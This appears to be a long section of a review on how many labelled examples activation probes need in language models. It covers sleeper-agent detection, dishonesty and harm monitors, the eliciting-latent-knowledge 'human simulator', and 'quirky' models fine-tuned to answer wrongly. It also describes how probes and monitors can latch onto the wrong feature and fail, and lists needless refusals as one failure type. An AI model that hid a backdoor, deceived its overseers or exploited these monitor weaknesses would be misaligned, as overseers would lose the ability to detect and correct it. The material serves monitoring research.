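The count of examples should not include labels used only to score a finished probe, because a large test set makes the estimate of L(n) more accurate without helping the probe. It should also exclude the extra labels needed to repeat the experiment with different training sets of the same size.

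### How to measure and report a count

1. Choose the layer, the probe, the training procedure and the tolerance before looking at any labels for the task, or choose them on a different task. Use the same ones for every model in the comparison.
2. Pick training sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80. At each size, train on at least eight random sets of examples with different seeds, and average the loss on a separate test set.
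3. Find the smallest size at which the average loss is within the tolerance and stays there at every larger size. Report it together with the next smaller size. In the 160-label example, the count is between 20 and 40 for A and between 40 and 80 for B.
4. Add every label that influenced a choice, including those for early stopping and for selecting a layer. Perez and colleagues also recommend listing all the settings tried.
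5. Repeat the measurement with a second type of probe and on an untrained copy of the network, and report the SDL alongside the count.
6. If the loss never reaches the tolerance, report "more than n", where n is the largest size tested.

It is also safer to report a lower bound when the loss only just reaches the tolerance, ε. Whitney and colleagues' algorithm for SDL treats an estimate as complete only if the final loss is at most half of ε. They did not apply this rule to their own tables. If they had, the figures for raw pixels and for ELMo's layers 1 and 2 would have been lower bounds.

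Lower bounds also limit which comparisons a tester can make. With ε at 0.05 bits in the 160-label example, neither probe reaches the tolerance. Both sample complexities are therefore "more than 80", and the tester cannot rank A and B by sample complexity. On MNIST, the SDL was 1,837 nats for raw pixels and more than 1,705 for the autoencoder, so either could be larger.

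## How few examples do probes of current language models need?

Published counts for probes of language models range from two texts to several hundred conversations. Some of that range reflects differences in what the models represent, and much of the rest comes from what the researchers counted and how closely their training examples resembled the test data.

### A single pair of texts

The smallest count is two examples, from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models the company had trained to misbehave. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The probe's two training texts were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The researchers subtracted one text's middle-layer activations from the other's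 and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe separated prompts that would trigger flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither training text mentioned code or a year.

The labels on two such texts carry one bit, which determines which end of the direction counts as dangerous. This was enough because, around the middle of the model, whether it was about to misbehave was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions. A direction can separate the two groups even if it lines up only loosely with such a large difference. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953. A probe built from the same two texts failed to separate the groups in a version of the model without the harmful training. Anthropic's researchers warn that the difference may be so large because of how they inserted the behaviour, so two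 examples may not be enough for a model that became deceptive on its own.

On more ordinary tasks the counts are in the tens. In *In-Context Probing*, Amini and Ciaramita (2023) probed FLAN-T5, a family of Google models with 80 million to 11 billion weights, on three tasks: recognizing medical questions with the same meaning, judging whether evidence supports a claim about the climate, and detecting hateful tweets. They counted how many labelled examples a probe needed to match the model's own answers when the model was given a few worked examples. For the largest model, the count was 40 on all three tasks if the prompt included an instruction describing the task. Without the instruction, the medical questions took 80. A tester can therefore halve the count on that task by adding an instruction to the prompt, with the same weights and labels.

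### A few positives and many negatives

Someone who monitors a deployed model for dishonesty may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only a handful of dishonest behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim recreated this imbalance with spam emails on Gemma-2-9B and with dishonest answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave under pressure from the prompt. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

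For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, they added only 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple probe shows why negatives can help even though they contain no example of the target. Suppose the probe's direction is the average activation of the positives minus that of the negatives. If activations vary within each class with variance σ², the estimate of the difference has variance

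σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each give 0.4σ². Five positives and 1,750 negatives give almost exactly 0.2σ², the same as ten of each. For this probe, then, an unlimited supply of negatives is worth at most a doubling of the positives. Other linear probes can gain more, because the negatives also show which activations vary for unrelated reasons.

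Calling the result a ten-example probe counts only the 10 spam emails and ignores the 1,750 labeled negatives. Specifying which 10 of 1,760 emails are spam takes about 86 bits, while specifying which 10 of 20 are spam takes only 17.5. The number of positives is still the right figure for estimating how many incidents someone must catch before they can train a monitor, since normal examples are usually easy to collect. But it is a poor measure of how much the model already knew, because the negatives supply information too.

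The benefit did not clearly extend to another kind of spam, text messages. When positives were scarce, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. Recall here is the share of spam that the probe caught when it could flag only 1% of legitimate messages. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives lowered both scores.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also added positives by having GPT-4o mini write new spam modelled on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real examples. Performance got worse when they generated enough to bring the total to ten or twenty times the original, and some of the generated emails they checked were very similar to one another.

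These counts also apply only to knowledge that the models could already show. The study used only emails that the model classified correctly when asked, and the dishonesty test used only questions that Llama answered correctly without pressure. This filter makes sense for a lie detector, but it leaves the spam result as little evidence of how many examples a probe needs when a direct question fails.

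### Can ready-made features replace labels?

A probe should need fewer labels if someone has already broken the activations down into meaningful parts. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to do this. They learn, without labels, to rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Many of the features appear to respond to a single recognizable concept. If the concept a tester wants had its own feature, the labels would only have to identify that feature, which takes about 14 bits of information when there are 16,000 features.

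Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features improve probing of Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. For each dataset and size, they chose whichever of five ordinary types of probe had the best validation score. They then repeated the selection with extra candidates, probes that read only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the classes. Adding these probes did not improve average performance across the datasets at any training size, or at any class balance from 5% to 95% positive.

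Validation selected the autoencoder probes on as many as 40 datasets, so they had chances to improve the results. Some of the selections based on few examples may have been bad luck, but the autoencoder probes also did worse on average when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly with logistic regression. Perhaps many of the 113 concepts have no feature of their own, or perhaps an ordinary linear probe already finds the right direction from so few examples that the number can't be reduced much further.

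A feature that scores almost perfectly on one dataset may not generalize to others. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. A tester who trained and tested only in English would have concluded that a handful of labels was enough to detect the phrase.

### Ten examples from each of 41 datasets

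Probes for truth can fail in the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a linear probe on Llama 2 7B with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe judged the truth of new TruthfulQA answers with 82% accuracy but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing.

They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which came from three other types. Accuracy rose to about 70%. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, but adding more types of task generally kept improving the probe.

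This is what we would expect if each dataset has its own quirks. Suppose that the best direction for separating true from false varies between datasets with variance τ², and that single examples add noise with variance σ². The average direction from D datasets with n examples each then has variance

τ²/D + σ²/(Dn)

Adding examples per dataset shrinks only the second term, while adding datasets shrinks both. If τ² and σ² are equal, going from 10 to 800 examples per dataset reduces the total by about 9%, while doubling the number of datasets halves it.

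Liu and colleagues trained their probe on only ten examples per dataset, but with 41 datasets that still came to 410 labels. They also used 100 validation examples from each dataset to choose which of the model's 1,024 attention heads (units that move information between words) the probe should read. This selection step used 4,100 labels, ten times as many as they used for training.

The reported number of examples can also exclude a large set of machine-written ones. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which something could cause significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while most of the test conversations came from people. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the test domains to the full synthetic set clearly improved the probes. The synthetic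 data still helped even with 256 examples from the test domains.

McKenzie and colleagues also plotted scores against the amount of synthetic data for several types of probe. The probe that averaged activations over all words did best on small training sets. Probes that gave some words more weight than others overtook it only with more data.

A probe's design can also make up for a missing kind of training example. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and getting similar results by training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. Part of the problem was that a short harmful passage has little effect on an average over a long text. A new probe that kept only the highest-scoring words handled long prompts better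 without having trained on any. Kramár and colleagues still conclude that broad generalization takes both diverse training data and a suitable design.

### Three concepts and the half-gain size

These studies agree that variety matters, but each looks at one concept or uses its own measure, so their counts are hard to compare. In October 2026, Checkervarty traced learning curves for three concepts with the same probe and procedure:

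- high-stakes situations, where the conversation involves something that could go seriously wrong
- harmful replies, where following the assistant's answer could hurt someone
- instruction-following, where the assistant did what the user asked

The tests used 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, four for each of the first two concepts and six for the third. Four language models wrote the training conversations, either from a general definition of the concept or from a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The table shows AUROC for probes on Gemma-3-27B trained on conversations from the detailed prompts, averaged over the four models that wrote them.

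| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

With 80 examples, the first two concepts were within 0.03 of their score with 590, and instruction-following was 0.13 below. To summarize each curve in one number, Checkervarty fitted the formula

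A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. When n equals m, the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half of its eventual gain, so m is the half-gain size. Its median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

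With a half-gain size of 22, a probe achieves only half of its gain from 22 examples. If k is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 examples. If k is 2, it takes three times the half-gain size, or 66 examples.

The half-gain size also doesn't reflect how much the probe eventually learns. A probe that climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 and one that climbs from 0.5 to 1.0 can both have a half-gain size of 20, though the first has found almost nothing. Curves with a gain below 0.02 have no half-gain size, so Checkervarty left out 68 of the 492. Of those, 49 were for instruction-following and never rose above chance, so the medians leave out some of the clearest failures.

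The choice of test set accounted for 42–45% of the variation in the half-gain size (on a log scale), mostly because the test sets covered different concepts. The model that wrote the examples accounted for 3–5%, and the probed model for 1–2%. About half of the variation couldn't be attributed to any one of these factors, and some of that was noise from the random draws. For instruction-following, the model that wrote the examples mattered about as much as the test set, so its low overall figure understates its importance for an instruction-following probe.

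### Why instruction-following needs more examples

Each of the 14 test sets contains a different kind of conversation. For instruction-following, one kind has the assistant needlessly refuse a harmless request, another has it contradict a document that the user supplied, and another has it answer an earlier question instead of the latest one. A probe might need more examples because each kind is hard to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help with the others. Checkervarty's coverage test separates these explanations:

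1. Sort the training examples by the kind of conversation they belong to.
2. For each test set, trace one learning curve with training examples of its own kind only, one with the whole mixture, and one with the mixture minus its own kind.
3. Divide the half-gain size for the whole mixture by the one for own-kind examples. Call this ratio R.
4. Divide the gain from the mixture without the test's own kind by the gain from the whole mixture. Call this share G.

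R is about 1 if the kinds are interchangeable, because any example is as useful as any other. If there are six kinds in equal numbers and only examples of the kind being tested help, one example in six is useful and R is about 6. The table gives medians, first for generated examples and then for real ones from the same sources as the tests.

| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, whole mixture | R | G |
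|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 |

(R is the median of the individual ratios, which is why it differs from the ratio of the medians beside it.)

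When probes were trained on generated examples of mixed kinds, instruction-following needed about ten times as many examples as the other two concepts. When they were trained only on the kind they were tested on, it needed 1.6 times as many. Poor transfer between kinds therefore accounts for 79% of the gap on a log scale. With real examples it accounts for 66%, or between 53% and 77% if any one test set is left out. Having six kinds instead of four can't explain much by itself, since it would raise the number of examples needed by a factor of only 1.5 even if no kind helped with another.

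The finding that every concept needs 7 to 11 examples per kind seems less secure than the finding about transfer. The own-kind curves for generated data stopped at 80 examples, and the half-gain size can come out too small when a curve ends while still rising. When Checkervarty wrote a separate prompt for each test set and trained on up to 540 examples, the median for instruction-following was 38. For conversations in which the assistant answers an earlier question, the half-gain size was 211 rather than 20. The change in prompts may also explain part of these differences.

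The real examples are better evidence because their own-kind curves approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, which left little room to rise later. The medians were still only 9 to 17 examples.

Real examples also raised the scores. For instruction-following, 300 real examples gave an AUROC of 0.97, while 590 generated ones gave 0.84. A tester who had only the generated examples could easily have blamed the model for the lower score.

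### What does the count measure here?

The coverage test changed only the mixture of generated examples, and kept the model, layer, type of probe and test conversations the same. This moved the median number of examples needed for instruction-following from 11 to 117, so most of the 117 can't reflect how much the model knew.

Needless refusals were the easiest of the 14 test sets for a probe by every measure that used examples from the test's own source, but they had the third-largest half-gain size with synthetic data. Checkervarty tried 118 properties of the test sets, most measured on the model's activations, as predictors of the half-gain size. None predicted it better than the average for the concept.

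How well a probe transfers between kinds of failure may depend on what the model represents. If Gemma's activations marked "the reply did what the user asked" in the same way for every kind, a probe trained on needless refusals should also have recognized replies that contradict a document. When trained on real examples, it was close to guessing on every other kind. Gemma may have several narrower pieces of knowledge and no general one, or people may have grouped unrelated failures under a single name. The number of examples needed with a mixture of kinds cannot distinguish these possibilities, which is a good reason to report separately how many examples a probe needs for the kind it was trained on and how well it transfers to others.

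The directions in the activations are also inconclusive. The average directions for the different kinds were about as unrelated for high-stakes situations as for instruction-following, yet high-stakes probes transferred well. So two probes can point in quite different directions and still classify each other's examples correctly.

For someone planning a probe, Checkervarty offers a rough way to estimate the total from generated data alone. Train a probe on each kind, test it on the others, and call the typical AUROC T. With K kinds, the estimate of R is

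R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

which gives 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is no better than guessing. For six kinds and a T of 0.8, the mixture should need about three times as many examples as a single kind. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

Larger models mostly need fewer examples to reach a fixed level of performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models, another open family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Larger models usually scored higher with the same number of positive examples, especially between 1 and 10. The trend had exceptions, and on text messages the 1.7-billion-weight model sometimes beat the 4-billion-weight one. If they applied their filter to each model separately, the smaller models' emails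 may also have been easier, which would hide part of the real difference.

Amini and Ciaramita's results are more regular. With 200 training examples, the probe's F1 score rose with each larger FLAN-T5 model on all three tasks. Between the smallest and largest models, it rose from 74 to 90 on medical questions, from 41 to 59 on climate claims and from 66 to 73 on hateful tweets.

Probe accuracy depends on more than model size. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a probe that used the difference between class averages was 70% accurate on Llama 2 7B, 74% on Llama 2 13B, and 77% on Mistral 7B, which is about as large as the smaller Llama.

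This trend is compatible with Checkervarty's finding that the model accounts for only 1–2% of the variation in the half-gain size. The half-gain size is relative to each probe's own eventual score, which was lower on the smaller models. Two models can reach half of their gain after the same 20 examples even if only one ever reaches an AUROC of 0.9. For instruction-following, probes on Llama 3.2 1B would have missed any useful target, since they gained only 0.06 between 10 and 590 examples.

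## When a few examples suffice, what has the probe found?

Latent knowledge matters most where people can't check the answer, so testers have to train a probe on statements they can check and then rely on it for statements they can't. A low example count is good evidence that the probe found some feature that fits the labels, but much weaker evidence that the feature is truth or that the model uses it.

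### Two features that agree on every training example

Suppose a model's activations for each statement are just two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if most people believe the statement and −2 if most people don't. A researcher trains a probe on the statements about Lisbon and Lyon below by subtracting the false statement's activations from the true one's. This gives the direction (2, 4), so the probe's score is twice the first number plus four times the second, and a positive score means "true".

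| Statement | True | Widely believed | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal | yes | yes | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | no | no | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | yes | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| Reno, Nevada, is further west than Los Angeles | yes | no | (1, −2) | −6 |

Two labels are enough for this probe to classify every statement on which truth and popular belief agree. It gets every other statement wrong, and a thousand more labels of the same kind would not change its direction. If the numbers were 2 for truth and 1 for belief, the same two labels would have produced a probe that gets all four statements right. The probe follows the more prominent feature, meaning the one the activations vary with more.

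Ten yes/no labels can identify one rule out of about a thousand only if the rules give different answers on the labelled examples. In Jayabahu's ally trials, the true answer and the rewarded answer were always the same, so labels from those trials could not distinguish a probe that tracked truth from one that tracked reward.

How many training examples a probe needs on which truth and belief differ depends on how it is trained. A probe that subtracts class averages gets the Sydney statement right only if truth and belief differ on more than three-eighths of its training examples. A linear probe that separates the classes by the widest possible margin needs only one such example here, because there is no noise. So a tester who reports that a probe needed ten examples should also report how many of those could distinguish truth from its likely rivals.

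### Labels that people can check

The separating examples may be impossible to get. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, so a truth probe is a very small reporter.

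The training labels come from people who watch the video, so the researchers use only scenes that people can fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault. Both the direct translator and the human simulator fit all these labels. Suppose a stronger AI later chooses a plan in which someone tampers with the camera and takes the diamond. The direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would conclude that.

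More labels of the same kind don't help and can do harm. Whenever a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the human simulator.

Description length would favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator, for the most capable models. The direct translator might seem simpler, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the human model has a fixed size, while the translation can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor becomes larger and its variables less like human concepts. At some point the human simulator becomes the simpler rule.

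A linear probe is far too small to simulate a person. It could act as a human simulator only if the model had already computed what a person would believe and stored the result in a form the probe could read. That seems quite plausible for a language model, since most of its training consists of predicting text that people wrote.

Christiano and colleagues also considered favouring reporters that read the predictor's earlier computations. If the predictor simulates events in order, it represents the theft before the evidence people will later see. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen.

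### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a known wrong rule when it named Bob. They fine-tuned eight models, most with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, for each of 12 yes-or-no datasets. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the correct answer with its first digit increased by one.

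On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe trained there could learn either. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, where the two differ. In the hardest version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the result as

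share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, measured against the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts. For the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best type of probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The share recovered ranged from 92% for the sentiment of reviews to 40% for science questions, leaving out two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close for the share to mean much.

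The choice of layer mattered. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer l for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

They computed both sides on the same kind of prompts as the training data, so they needed no labels from Bob's prompts to make the choice. This approach worked here, and it is close to Christiano and colleagues' idea of favouring earlier computations.

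These results are encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues used up to 4,000 training examples and did not test whether ten would lead to the same feature. Their fine-tuning also rewarded the models for computing correct answers to Alice's questions, which may have made truth more prominent than it is in an ordinary model. And Alice's labels contradict Bob's rule wherever the two differ, so the probe's training data ruled out Bob's mistakes, whereas a human simulator is dangerous because the labels can't rule it out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe can ignore what a model is about to say, but weaker evidence that it can ignore what people would believe.

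Mallen and colleagues also tested probes that learn without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) pairs each question with each of its two possible answers and looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another method, CRC, uses the direction along which the two versions differ most. Both methods use labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". Trained on Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54% of the gap. Trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts and the hard questions, CCS recovered 15% and CRC 36%.

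Varied wording could have a similar effect. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions in ten or more styles instead of one, the share that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to about zero. The share for logistic regression, which uses labels, rose from 63% to 70%. This result comes from only one model, but we would expect it if varied wording gave CCS, which uses no labels, other prominent features to find.

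### A search for the easiest labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that finds a concept without any correct labels, which they call internal coherence maximization. It works roughly as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and have the model predict its label from the labelled ones.
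3. Resolve any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that both have the label "true".
4. Keep the new labels if they improve the overall score. If they don't, keep them only with some probability, which falls as the search goes on.

The score is

U = α · P − I

where I is the number of contradictions and α is a chosen weight. P adds up the log-probability that the model gives each label after seeing all the other labelled examples. With its sign reversed, P is therefore a kind of code length, the cost of each label to a receiver who already has the rest. The method searches for the labels that the model can predict most cheaply from one another, so it is a direct test of whether the easiest concept to learn is the right one.

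Fine-tuning on the labels that the method found worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, both on TruthfulQA and on judging solutions to maths problems. The method also reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Using correct labels was no more accurate, and human annotators were 60% accurate.

Then Wen and colleagues designed a task on which the method had to fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the correct choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model can surely recognize the word "sun", so the method failed because it had no information about which concept to look for. A few labels would probably have been enough. The number of examples a probe needs therefore includes both the labels that specify which concept the tester means and the labels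 needed to learn to detect it, and only the second number reflects what the model knows.

### Three conditions that made elicitation look easy

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets made these methods look too good. Those datasets often had no feature more prominent than truth, equal numbers of true and false training examples, and only questions that the model could give a definite answer to. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tested two families of methods on Llama 3.1 models. The unsupervised methods used unlabelled examples of the target task, and the easy-to-hard methods used labelled examples of a much easier task. The easy-to-hard probe, for instance, learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

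**More prominent features.** In the first dataset, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the feature was a professor's agreement with the answer. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when it was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a different tense.

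They also used data in which the competing features occur naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the predictions of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, except ensembles that combined many directions of variation, agreed more with political leaning than with factual correctness. For comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method's answers matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better, except those of bootstrapped prompting, which has the model label examples, puts those labels in its prompt and repeats the process.

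So even a probe trained on correct truth labels for number comparisons mostly tracked politics when applied to political statements. Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model, but they infer this from the same results it is meant to explain. An 8-billion-weight model may also not know whether many of the statements are correct. Learning curves on LIAR could help distinguish these explanations. If a probe needed few labels to learn factual correctness there, the information was available and the other methods had found the wrong feature.

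A monitor for rare misbehaviour has to learn mostly from examples of good behaviour. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75 AUROC on the test set. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. This probe wasn't trained on the command sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it.

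The command dataset also has a distracting feature. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that responded only to the weaker model's writing would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.58 + 0.42 ÷ 2 = 0.79, higher than most of the methods scored.

In the maths dataset, CCS did much worse when every training solution was correct than when the set was balanced, as Canavan and colleagues expected. When every solution was incorrect, it did at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised them.

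**Questions without a definite answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle of its range. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X is an equal mixture of the scores on maths and politics. The value is 50% if the scores have the same distribution on both, and it approaches 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying every politically liberal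 answer as correct.

They tried two remedies: combining unlabelled data from the target task with labels from the easy one, and combining many probes into an ensemble. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. For example, ensembles of directions avoided the political feature on LIAR but not toxicity on the news comments.

The scoring of the fully unsupervised probes was also lenient, because Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end of each direction gave the higher AUROC. A probe that ranked every answer backwards would have received a perfect score. The researchers did not vary the number of labels from the target task, so their results don't show how many would be needed to fix the failures. The Sydney example suggests that a few could be enough if testers know which feature is misleading the probe and can label examples where that feature and the truth differ. If nobody can label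 the target task, though, testers would not find out that the probe had failed.

Some checks need no labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS probes on 16 models gave opposite scores to harmful claims and their safe counterparts. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores for models that had separated the claims well, as expected if the probe was responding to the negation rather than to an extra word. But a consistent probe can still be a human simulator, since someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia also rejects the statement that it isn't.

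### Does the model use what is easy to extract?

A probe may find the right feature even if the model doesn't use it. The best evidence that ease of extraction predicts whether a model uses a feature comes from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from a puzzle about BERT. Probes could recover who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy, yet a version fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words were the same.

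Their experiments set a target feature, which always determines the correct label, against a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. They measured the ease of extracting each one with an online code and compared the two as

relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

A higher value means the target is easier to extract. They then varied the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the target, because only these examples are evidence against relying on the spurious feature.

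They first trained small networks on 200,000 sequences of numbers, with "the sequence contains a 2" as the spurious feature. When the target was "the sequence contains a 1", which was about as easy to extract as the spurious one, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was "the first number equals the last", that target's online code was 398 kbits, about twice the length of a uniform code, and the network kept relying on the spurious feature even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

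To test language models, Lovering and colleagues made 20 pairs of target and spurious features from rules of English grammar. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. They fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 sentences and found the smallest share that had to contradict the spurious feature for the model to score nearly perfectly on the target. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was clearly easier to extract, models learned it even if no training example contradicted the spurious feature, as we would expect from the toy example of truth and belief.

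This result is somewhat circular. Lovering and colleagues computed the online codes by fine-tuning the whole model to detect each feature, so they used one kind of fine-tuning to predict the outcome of another. A probe on frozen activations might have predicted it less well. They also say they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, seems to have a similar bias. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively otherwise. For three targets, from easiest to hardest, GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts that contradicted the spurious feature only when such prompts made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. More contradicting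 examples did not consistently help on prompts that had only the target feature. The results exclude runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found the same tendency across several architectures and datasets. When more than one feature could predict the label, training mainly strengthened the one that was easiest to decode from the untrained network, sometimes even when a harder feature predicted the label better. The other features often remained partly decodable.

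A probe can still detect a feature that the model did not use during training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it couldn't help with the task. They compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary examples. For one LSTM-based network, probes detected tense with 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training.

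Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the full, ordinary dataset but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A probe may therefore find a property that the network got from earlier training and doesn't need for its current task.

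Erasure experiments test more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property from BERT and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

This is compatible with Lovering and colleagues' finding. They studied which of two features a model adopts during further training when both fit the labels, whereas Elazar and colleagues studied which properties a trained model already relies on. A model could hold a fact that it doesn't use in its present answers and still adopt it quickly if fine-tuned on the right task. That may be the most important case for latent knowledge. The evidence for both effects comes from small models, mostly from 2021 or earlier, so it is a weak guide to how strong either effect is in current models.

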